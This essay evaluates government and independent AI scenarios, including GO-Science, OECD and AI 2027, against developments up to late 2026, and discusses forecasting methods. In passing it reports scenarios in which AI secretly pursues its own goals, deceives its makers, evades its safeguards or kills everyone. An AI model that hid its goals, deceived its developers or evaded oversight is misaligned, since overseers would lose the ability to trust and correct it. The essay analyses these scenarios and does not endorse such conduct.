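| Scenario | AI by 2030 | Turning points in 2025 | What happened by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source developers combine narrow systems into agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Attacks and accidents follow. | Conflict cuts the supply of AI chips, so open-source researchers work on systems that need less computing power. | Cheaper open models arrived, but large companies built the leading agents, and their spending on computing rose sharply. |
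| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Capable but narrow systems, including robots and self-driving vehicles, replace workers in several industries. | A shortage of data centres pushes developers from general systems to narrow ones. | Developers kept building general systems, and people used them almost entirely for work on computers. |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems, some from authoritarian states, make fraud and disinformation common. | Authoritarian states sell cheap AI abroad, and criminals adapt open models for phishing. | A Chinese company released a cheaply trained model in January 2025, but the best systems became much more than moderately capable. |
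| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A company launches what it calls AGI. It can work on a task for days or weeks, and evaluators don't trust their own tests of it. | A new architecture keeps progress going, and an AI-driven medical advance wins over the public. | A new way of training models to reason kept progress going, but the public remained divided. |
| AI Disappoints | AI still struggles with complex reasoning and good-quality video, and usually needs close supervision. | Investors pull out, causing a brief financial crisis. | Outside funding for AI companies more than tripled in 2025. |

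Most of the evidence in the last column comes from the report that GO-Science published with its new scenarios in June 2026. The best match is the "Wild West" turning point about cheap AI from authoritarian states. GO-Science published the set in April 2025, three months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model, but the text is dated January 2024, so this looks like foresight. The worst miss is the expected shift to narrow systems, because the whole workforce scenario depended on it.

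No single scenario closely resembles 2026, which has the long-running agents of "Knife's Edge" and the Chinese competition of "Wild West". The effect on British jobs has so far been closer to "AI Disappoints". By 2026 only about a quarter of British firms used AI, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees did. GO-Science had written that the real future would probably contain elements of all five scenarios, but that forecast was so broad that most outcomes would fit it.

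Events have ruled out the AI capabilities described in one scenario, "AI Disappoints", in which systems in 2030 still struggle with tasks that take several steps. The research organisation METR measures how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that AI can complete about half the time. According to figures GO-Science quotes, that time rose from about 4 minutes for the best models in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Investors could still lose confidence before 2030, but a financial crisis wouldn't make existing models less capable.

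The 2023 set also listed "wildcards", which GO-Science considered possible by 2030 but not likely. In one, people become less sociable because AI meets their social needs. In GO-Science's 2026 set, many young people depend on AI companions for friendship and romance even in the least disruptive scenario.

### What the replacement changed

The new set kept the morphological method, the end date of 2030, the number of scenarios and the rule against including new British policies. It divided the scenarios by the speed of AI progress. In "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", progress slows after 2028. AI causes little disruption in "Slow Burn", but in "Open Frontier" anyone can download very capable models, and attackers usually outpace defenders. Progress continues at its recent rate in "Augmented Growth", where people remain involved in most work, and in "Transformation Economy", where AI replaces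 many workers. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at almost everything and secretly pursues its own goals.

GO-Science again scored each scenario from 1 to 5:

| Critical uncertainty | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Openness of access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
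| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Job losses | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The biggest improvement is an entirely new scenario, "Augmented Growth". It scores 5 for global cooperation, so officials can now test a policy in a world where governments work well together, which the old set didn't allow. GO-Science added the scenario to better balance risks and opportunities. Members of the public who had discussed the 2023 scenarios found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits, as might be expected, since GO-Science had left out every largely benign future.

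The new set also has no scenario in which AI stops improving now, a gap the old set didn't have. Even the new set's lowest capability score means AI "substantially more capable" than the systems of 2026. An official planning a large programme of data centres might well want to test the plan against a future without further improvement.

GO-Science gave no likelihoods, arguing that uncertainty, unlike risk, can't be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. The scenarios also overlap, and the future could move from one to another, so dividing 100% among them would make no sense. This objection applies less to the three speeds of progress. GO-Science could have defined those as separate ranges and estimated the chance of each.

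GO-Science made some judgements of likelihood anyway. It renamed "AI Disappoints" partly because it now thought AI "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". It also expects a few companies to go on dominating the most advanced AI until 2030, although in "Open Frontier" many companies and countries compete at that level. It evidently doubts that scenario, but doesn't say how much.

### Plateaus that have already failed

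Other organisations did include a plateau in their scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published five scenarios in July 2025. CFG's *The future of AI* describes them as ranging from a new "AI winter", when progress and funding dry up, to an "intelligence explosion". CFG chose them for their plausibility and to provoke discussion. It had studied earlier work by RAND, Shell and climate modellers, and took from it the idea of combining stories with figures and testing technological change against outside shocks.

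CFG argued that progress could stop if developers ran short of computing power, data, money or new ideas, since the observed link between larger models and better performance isn't a law of nature. It also wrote that if the trend continued, AI agents could soon handle software tasks that take people days or weeks. By early 2026, continued progress looked like the better forecast, though nothing so far rules out an AI winter beginning in 2027.

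The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), was more specific. It described futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They interviewed nine researchers, asked a larger group of experts to review the scenarios, and extended METR's trends to mid-2030. The table shows the length of tasks that AI could complete at least half the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert.

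| Task | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over a month |
| Hard mathematics problems | 3 hours | 17 days | Over a month | Over a month |
| Using a computer | 3 minutes | 3 hours | Over a month | Over a month |
| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days | Over a month |

These figures depend on simple assumptions about how often task length doubles. If progress stalls, the length doubles once and then stops, so the starting point for software must have been about 2 hours. If progress continues, the length keeps doubling about every seven months. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and if it accelerates, each takes 10% less time. In the accelerating case, if the first doubling takes 7 months, the second takes 6.3, and all the doublings together take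 no more than 7 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 70 months. On paper, AI could then complete software tasks of any length in under six years.

Even the acceleration scenario was too slow at first. Task length has to double about 2.6 times to go from 2 hours to 12. Counting from October 2025, when the paper's evidence ends, that would take about 23 months if progress slowed, 18 if it continued and 17 if it accelerated. METR's figure had reached 12 hours by February 2026, after four months, so the stall scenario was out of date on software in the month the OECD published it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR had moved to a larger set of tasks, which may account for some of the jump. But the new tasks would have to account for a threefold difference for the 4-hour limit to hold.

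Progress in mathematics is even harder to reconcile with the stall scenario, in which AI in 2030 can do some university-level mathematics but struggles with new kinds of problem. Hobbs and colleagues reported that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, had risen from 2% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. By September 2026 it was 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). That month Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which refuted a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. One of its models had found the central algorithm without human input.

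AI models have also improved at solving new problems outside mathematics. On OpenAI's release page for GPT-6 Astra, launched in 2026, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calls the model a "step change" in solving unfamiliar environments and in learning how to do so. OpenAI chose the quotation to advertise its product, but the foundation designs its tests to measure AI's weakness with unfamiliar problems.

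The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had turned off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access. Real companies would be harder to attack. But the models worked unaided, which AI in the British "AI Disappoints" scenario could rarely do even in 2030.

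All this rules out a plateau at the level of 2025, but AI could still plateau later. Hobbs and colleagues noted that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then stop, and that progress in robotics could stall even if software kept improving. One of their variations, "Simple AI Agents", came closer to events. In it, progress mostly stalls, but AI gets better at checking its own work and can do complex software tasks. However, AI in this variation still struggles to come up with new ideas.

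GO-Science's "Slow Burn" is easily consistent with the security results, because AI in that scenario already outperforms experts in software and cybersecurity. It fits the results in mathematics less well. GO-Science's lowest capability score describes AI that supports discoveries but can't drive breakthroughs by itself, and four months after publication an AI system drove a breakthrough in mathematics by itself. GO-Science also expected AI in "Slow Burn" to remain weak at open-ended work, and later evidence supports this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI found that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its staff on any task taken from its own work. The models often reused old ideas and settled for their first attempt. AI has therefore moved beyond "Slow Burn" in mathematics, but the scenario is still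 a reasonable description of how AI might develop in other fields.

### Why AI strains the method

GO-Science published its first set of scenarios more than a year after writing it, and replaced it fourteen months later. That pace would be quick for a government studying energy or transport, but it is slow for AI. The 2026 report cites an estimate that task lengths double about every seven months, but its own figures show a rise from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 23 months, which means doubling about every three. At the slower rate, the best models would have reached only about 40 minutes. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from 2026, also estimated faster growth, at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, though it expected the pace to slow again in 2026 or 2027.

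Researchers who study these trends closely have also been surprised. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the length of tasks that the model can do without first writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had estimated that models would reach 30-minute tasks by the end of the decade. They now think GPT-6 Astra can probably do tasks of between 15 and 40 minutes, but it solved too many of their test tasks for them to be more precise.

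One answer is to look less far ahead and revise more often. The appliedAI Institute's paper for European decision makers covers only the next 36 months. It projects what AI will be able to do instead of offering full scenarios, and sets out when to update the projections, using an automated research agent, a panel of experts and numbered versions. This approach would help with outdated figures, but it would be less useful to a ministry planning a power station or reforming its schools, since those decisions last far longer than three years.

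A revised set is also harder to judge when its scores have changed meaning. In GO-Science's 2023 set, a capability score of 1 meant AI that struggled with complex reasoning. In the 2026 set, it means AI that outperforms experts at software engineering and can finish tasks that take them days. Only the most capable systems in the 2023 set could do multi-day work, but now even the lowest score includes it. The 2023 scenario "Knife's Edge" scored 4 for safety, even though evaluators in the story feared that the system could evade its safeguards. GO-Science cut the score to 1 when it turned the scenario into "Take-Off", so that the score would match the story better. An official comparing the two tables might conclude that GO-Science had become much more worried about this future, when some of the change was a correction.

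Hobbs and colleagues tried to solve this with nine scales that the OECD had developed for abilities such as language, creativity and physical manipulation. A score of 5 means roughly human level. These scales are clearer than one that is redefined as the technology improves, but they have no levels above human ability. In the "Superintelligence" variation, seven of the nine scores are "greater than 5", which doesn't distinguish a system slightly better than the best scientists from one far beyond them.

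A fixed end date also hides disagreement about what happens afterwards. The first British set looked seven years ahead and its replacement less than four, but both end in 2030. Some of the OECD's experts expected slow progress until then but thought AI would reach the level of the "accelerates" scenario in later decades. A planner who looks only at 2030 would group them with people who think AI will never reach that level. GO-Science partly addresses this by adding an outlook to 2040 for each scenario. In its "Slow Burn" outlook, a sudden breakthrough after the slowdown could catch governments unprepared because they had relaxed.

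The British and OECD sets resemble each other, but this is weak evidence that either is right because they were not produced independently. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, also reviewed the 2026 British set. The AI Security Institute helped to produce the British set, and one of its staff was among the OECD's nine interviewees. The most extreme scenario in each set uses the same words to describe robots handling "complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments in many industries and roles". The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* states that the OECD scenarios contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Members of that report's writing team had advised on the OECD scenarios, and GO-Science then cited the report as evidence.

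Overlap like this is hard to avoid in a small field, and it didn't produce complete agreement. Hobbs and colleagues thought the evidence was too weak to rule out a stall in AI progress, while GO-Science concluded four months later that AI would continue to improve. But a minister who reads both documents shouldn't treat them as independent opinions.

Both sets also give similar amounts of space to futures that their own experts probably didn't consider equally likely. The outcomes that Hobbs and colleagues' interviewees expected by 2030 fell within the "slows" and "continues" scenarios, and the paper's arguments against a stall included the remark that some further improvement was likely. Yet all four scenarios got a full description, a historical comparison and two variations. GO-Science's set has two scenarios of slow progress, two of continued progress and one of take-off. People tend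 to spread probability evenly over whatever they are shown, so readers could infer chances of 40%, 40% and 20%, though GO-Science never suggested any such figures.

### Did the scenarios change any decisions?

GO-Science and the OECD would reply that they designed these sets to test policies, not to predict. For example, a policy on AI companions should probably protect children whether AI progress is fast or slow, and officials can test whether it does without knowing which to expect. Even an unlikely scenario can expose a weakness. A department that has replaced its staff with AI from one American company could see how dependent it is by considering a scenario in which the United States restricts access.

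This is a fair defence against the complaint that no scenario came true, but it works less well for scenarios that events have excluded. If a department keeps a policy because the policy would succeed in a world where AI can't handle several steps of reasoning, the department has learned nothing about any future it could still face. It may also have used time it needed for the scenarios that are still possible.

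Another part of the defence, that the tests lead to better policies, can be checked. GO-Science wrote that departments across government had used its first set and that it was in regular demand. Its most detailed example is the Department of Health and Social Care, which used the 2026 framework to look for weak points in its plans. The department interviewed clinicians, regulators and academics, then refined the scenarios in response. GO-Science doesn't name a policy that the department adopted, changed or dropped as a result. The OECD's contribution to the safety report is also a documented use rather than a changed decision.

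The health department assumed that AI would be highly capable and kept only the "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off" scenarios, because it thought the important question was how the health system would use advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. That was probably sensible given what AI could do by late 2026. But GO-Science had declined to say how likely the slow scenarios were, and the department left them out without giving a probability that anyone could challenge.

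## What can one detailed AI scenario and thousands of simulation runs show?

GO-Science and the OECD each described several futures and didn't say which they expected. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described one future in detail, with dates, and called it their "best guess" about how superhuman AI might arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, the small group behind the scenario. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the group's material in a livelier style.

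The story begins in mid-2025 with AI agents that can order a burrito but often make mistakes. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds the largest data centres in the world and uses its models to speed up its own research. By March 2027 it has AI that can replace its best programmers, and over the rest of the year this leads to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything. The story has two endings, a "race" ending in which AI kills everyone and a "slowdown" ending in which humanity survives.

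The group wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025, then discarded the draft and started over. They say they weren't aiming for a particular ending. They finished the race ending first, then added a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. They also drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

### The most likely year and the median

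Many readers assumed the group expected superhuman AI by 2027. In November 2025 the group added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely (the mode), but that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's median is the date she thinks the event is as likely to come before as after.

Both statements can be true because forecasts of this kind are skewed. A technology can't arrive before today, but it could take decades. Suppose a forecaster gives these chances:

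| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 12% | 57% |
| 2030 | 10% | 67% |
| 2031 | 8% | 75% |
| Later | 25% | 100% |

She thinks 2027 is the most likely single year for the technology to arrive, but her median is 2029, and she thinks there is a 70% chance it will arrive after 2027.

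Real forecasts can be far more lopsided. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", AI so good at programming that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who helped write AI 2027, gave it a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. His median is less than three years after his 10% date but more than forty years before his 90% date.

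In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander told readers to think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", so about four-fifths of possible futures would be slower. That description is useful, but readers can't infer it from the scenario's title alone.

Writing a story one period at a time can also make its timeline too short. Suppose AI has to pass five milestones in a row, and each has a 60% chance of taking four months and a 40% chance of taking sixteen. A writer who picks the likelier option every time will predict a total of 20 months. But the chance that all five go quickly is 0.6^5, or about 8%, and the most likely total is 44 months, with two slow milestones. Simulations can avoid this mistake because they include slow steps as often as the forecaster thinks they occur.

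### From task lengths to dates

The group ran simulations to estimate when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines this as AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extends a trend in the time horizon, a measure of task length that METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

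METR's researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks. They then run an AI model on the same tasks, around eight times each according to *METR Time Horizons*, and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the model can do, not how long the model works, so a model with a two-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes people two hours. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

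The AI 2027 simulations used the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is much shorter than the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For example, if a model's odds of success are 1 to 1 on two-hour tasks and double each time the task length halves, they are 4 to 1 (80%) on 30-minute tasks.

The forecasters had to choose a value for each of these inputs:

- the 80% horizon at the start, which they set at 15 minutes
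- how long the horizon takes to double, with a central value of 4.5 months
- whether the doublings stay the same length or get shorter
- how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs
- how many months a company needs to make such a system cheap
- how much AI speeds up its own development along the way

Most of the model's inputs are ranges rather than single numbers. Each run of a Monte Carlo simulation draws one value from each range and produces one date for the arrival of the superhuman coder. The model's probability of arrival before 2028 is the share of runs that produce a date before 2028.

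FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff adapted the same models, got a median of 2032, several years later than Kokotajlo's. Its forecasters expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to slow progress. More runs wouldn't have settled this disagreement, because it was about the models' inputs.

### The curve behind the dates

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal reported that the forecasters gave about 40% probability to doublings of constant length and another 40% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. Lifland said a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten years, while his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic said a month and a half.

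The choice of curve matters a great deal. Counting in working hours, the horizon has to double about 10 times to go from 15 minutes to a month and a half, and about 16 times to reach ten years. Before any adjustment for costs or faster research, that takes:

| Horizon needed | Doublings always take 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
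| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |

If the doubling time stays constant, Lifland's much stricter requirement delays the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder by more than two years. If doublings accelerate, it adds only eight months, so the disagreement about how good the AI must be makes little difference to the forecast.

The accelerating curve also reaches infinity after 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, whatever time horizon it starts from. (The OECD's accelerating scenario has the same property.) As titotal pointed out, an AI that could do only a nanosecond of human work in 2025 would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. A Reddit user ran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds and still got a peak in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

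As titotal accepted, a curve that eventually fails can still be a good approximation for a few years. The more damaging complaint was that the forecasters had little evidence for this particular curve. METR's data showed faster growth in 2024 and 2025, but that could have been a temporary burst or a new constant rate. The model also included no uncertainty in the starting horizon or the 10% figure, though the latter had one of the largest effects on the result.

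Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes in their work. They dropped one of their arguments for acceleration and admitted that a graph they had publicised didn't match a typical run of their model. But they kept the curve, because they thought the step from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks was probably much easier than the step from one day to ten. They also still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. Their updated model gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for the arrival of superhuman coders, and a chance of roughly 25% to 40% that they would arrive by the end of 2027.

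The two sides disagreed most about whether such a model is worth having. titotal objected to people basing life decisions on it, while Kokotajlo and Lifland called it the least bad model available. *The practical value of flawed models* defended using imperfect models, even though its writer also distrusted the accelerating curve and set the curve's probability to almost zero when trying out the code. Someone choosing a career needs some view of when AI might replace programmers, and refusing to model the date won't provide one. That is a reason to use the model's output, but only as a rough opinion, and the smooth charts didn't encourage people to treat it that way.

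AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the earlier model in December 2025 and put full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. The shift was longer than the period the story covers, April 2025 to the end of 2027. The spread of dates from thousands of runs of the old model reflected only the forecasters' uncertainty about their inputs, so it couldn't show how wrong the model might be.

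### Grading the first year

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction, it estimated the pace of progress relative to the scenario. If the scenario has something happening after six months and it actually takes twelve, the pace is 0.5.

| Item | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
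| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. A simple average of the fifteen numerical predictions gave 75%, because seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The group preferred to average within each category and then across categories, because it thought computing power mattered less than what AI could do with it. It deserves some credit for choosing the less flattering method.

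The time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation run that produced superhuman coders in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty graph. Anyone who had checked progress against the published graph would have thought AI was advancing a third too slowly, when it was roughly keeping pace with that typical run.

The worst score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast because the whole second half of the story depends on it. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the score was low mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the speedup as of April 2025. They thought the speedup was growing about as fast as they had expected, but from a lower starting point.

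At 65% of the story's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected it slightly later, because computing power and research staff would probably grow more slowly.

Two months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reversed direction and brought Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought the horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him so much that he cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one. At 4 months per doubling, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

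By then the time horizon was becoming harder to measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% range as wide as 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could already do most of the test tasks. The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, which is over a year of progress at Kokotajlo's rate. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that measurement was still getting harder.

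In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the group's grade for AI 2027 to between 70% and 90%, but it no longer counted the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had included the bad miss on SWE-bench, or the late-2025 predictions about computing power. The scenario's account of early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", had held up well, but its account of mid-2026 had not, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort. The largest numerical error was in predicting public attention to AI, which did not increase in the survey the group had chosen.

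### Five months ahead of the story?

The scenario had looked too fast, but in November 2026 it began to look possibly too slow. METR had studied, from inside Anthropic, how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's main finding that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

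*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put real progress five months ahead of AI 2027. If 1.7 comes from 2^0.8, METR's full range gives 1.2 to 2.4, so the five-month lead is much less certain than it sounds. The evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

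Even the group's most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. All the forecasters now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

To get some of the new dates, the forecasters kept only the simulation runs that matched METR's estimate. This is a sensible way to learn from old runs. But if fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs match, the model may be wrong, in which case the matching runs also come from a faulty model. They looked for a fault but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

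### Different scorecards, different rules

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found the story's mid-2025 predictions only about a month behind at the end of September. A month is a large share of such a short period, so the result is closer to 65% than it seems. If five months of the story's events took six months in reality, progress ran at 83% of the story's pace. At that rate, the events of December 2027 would happen about six months late.

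FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compared passages from the story with real events but gave no score, because its forecaster didn't know how to measure a story's accuracy. In the story, training an AI to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. This closely matches Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, and that this ability had come from general improvements in coding and reasoning. The government in the story also sidelines individual "AI safety sympathizers", which FutureSearch compared with the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic, but the two match only on a generous reading. After these comparisons, FutureSearch moved its own date by just one year, from 2032 to 2031.

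AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades well-known predictions about AI as hits or misses, and only once they are settled. By August 2026, one of its five settled forecasts was a hit. Under that rule, the $500 billion valuation that came four months late would be a miss, whereas the AI Futures Project gave it partial credit. Hit-or-miss grading is better for someone whose plan depends on a deadline, but someone who wants to know whether the trend is right is better off with a measure of pace.

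In its first year, AI 2027 overestimated the pace of AI progress, while most forecasters underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with events and found that superforecasters, who have the best records in geopolitical forecasting, had underestimated progress the most. A reader who trusted AI 2027's numbers would perhaps still have been less wrong than one who ignored them.

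### What the detail is worth

Critics could check AI 2027 because it gave dates and figures instead of saying only that AI might advance quickly. Its published code also let titotal find mistakes that a chart alone would have hidden. To write in such detail, the group also had to work out steps that a date alone leaves out. For example, the scenario describes hacking ability as a by-product of coding ability, and a security agency could have prepared for that without believing in superintelligence by 2027.

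But each added detail makes the whole story less likely, even as it becomes easier to believe. On the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the goal the AI has in the story, and said any single guess about that goal would be unlikely to be right. The simulations estimate dates, so they can't show how likely it is that OpenBrain's AI deceives its makers or that the government takes a particular side.

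The two endings also share almost everything up to the point where they split, so a minister who reads both will learn how choices might matter if AI advances very fast, but very little about a future in which it doesn't. Readers also kept mistaking the story for a firm prediction. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published a post to correct common misunderstandings about its dates.

The early grades are weak evidence about the later chapters. As a reader of Second Thoughts pointed out, the story has ordinary progress until early 2027 and then an enormous leap, and getting the first part right doesn't show that the second will follow. In another comment on the same article, Lifland predicted that plenty of evidence for or against an explosion in AI progress would appear before "strong AGI" arrives, though it would need careful interpretation. METR's report is evidence of this kind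 because it bears directly on whether AI is speeding up AI research, but it provides much less evidence about how far that process can go.

### When a forecast changes the future

A prediction can affect the thing it predicts, which is called reflexivity. For example, a rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money. AI 2027 could have become more accurate if it persuaded companies that they were in a race, or less accurate if it frightened governments into slowing the race down.

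Within weeks of the scenario's publication, almost a million people had visited its website, and members of the group had spoken at Harvard and OpenAI. JD Vance, the US vice-president, said in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. None of this shows that anybody made a different decision because of it. OpenAI and Anthropic were already using AI to speed up their research before April 2025, so the scenario can't have given them the idea. The group's own grading suggests that the scenario didn't transform public opinion either, since the survey the group had chosen showed no rise in attention to AI. The clearest documented effects are on other forecasters, such as those at FutureSearch, who were already working on the question.

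A slowdown of that kind would make the forecast look wrong, just as a climate forecast can miss because governments cut emissions. In August 2026 the group therefore made its forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. That is more honest than guessing what politicians will do, but if there were a deliberate slowdown, nobody could tell whether the dates had been right.

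By November the forecasters were urging companies to pause and governments to reach an international agreement, so they were hoping for that. Earlier in 2026 they had published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes a course they recommend rather than the one they expect. It belongs to Berger's tradition of describing futures to aim for, so if governments follow it because they read it, that is the kind of reflexivity the writers wanted.

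## Can scenarios and probabilities be combined?

A planner can ask forecasters to estimate the probability of smaller, earlier events that would make one scenario more believable than another, without having to forecast a whole scenario. Scoblic and Tetlock proposed this in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020) to combine scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting, two methods that they thought had opposite faults.

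Scenarios can cover too wide a range of outcomes to guide decisions. Four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, for example, ran from triumph to collapse, and an official who has to prepare for everything between those extremes has learned very little about what to do. Forecasting questions have the opposite fault of being too narrow, because they must be so exact that a clairvoyant could answer them without asking what they mean. Forecasters can estimate the chance that a clash with the Chinese navy will kill at least two Americans by 31 December. But the official wants to know how far China will threaten American interests over the coming decades, and nobody can define that precisely enough to forecast it.

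Scoblic and Tetlock therefore wanted planners to write, for each scenario, a cluster of questions about signposts that anyone could observe fairly soon. For "Triumphant China", they suggested asking whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, and whether China's economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. They also suggested asking when China's state broadcaster would overtake Voice of America in Africa. If the forecasts across a cluster rise together, officials should reconsider their strategy.

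American intelligence agencies had been keeping lists of warning signs, such as large troop movements, since the early 1960s. But people who have imagined a scenario tend to see evidence for it everywhere, and analysts are poor at judging which events will matter. Exact questions leave less room for wishful readings of the evidence, and asking a varied set of them limits the damage from one badly chosen sign. Forecasts can also give a warning before anything has happened, which RAND's triggers for AGI policy can't do.

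### How a signpost changes the odds

Suppose a government gives slow AI progress a 30% chance, steady progress 50% and fast progress 20%. It chooses a signpost, such as AI running a small company unaided for a month by the end of next year. Its advisers think this has a 10% chance of happening if progress is slow, 40% if steady and 90% if fast. If it happens, the government updates each scenario's probability by multiplying it by the chance of the signpost in that scenario, then dividing the result by the total for all three scenarios.

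| Scenario | Before | Chance of signpost | Product | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 10% | 3% | 7% | 46% |
| Steady | 50% | 40% | 20% | 49% | 51% |
| Fast | 20% | 90% | 18% | 44% | 3% |
| Total | 100% | | 41% | 100% | 100% |

The chance of fast progress more than doubles if the signpost appears and falls almost to zero if it doesn't. The chance of steady progress hardly changes in either case, so a government that mainly wanted to know about steady progress would need a different signpost.

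The total of 41% is the government's own forecast for the signpost. If good forecasters raise that figure to 60% based on new information, and that information affects the chances of the scenarios only by changing the chance of the signpost, the chance of fast progress is already 0.6 × 44% + 0.4 × 3%, or about 28%. This is the early warning that Scoblic and Tetlock had in mind.

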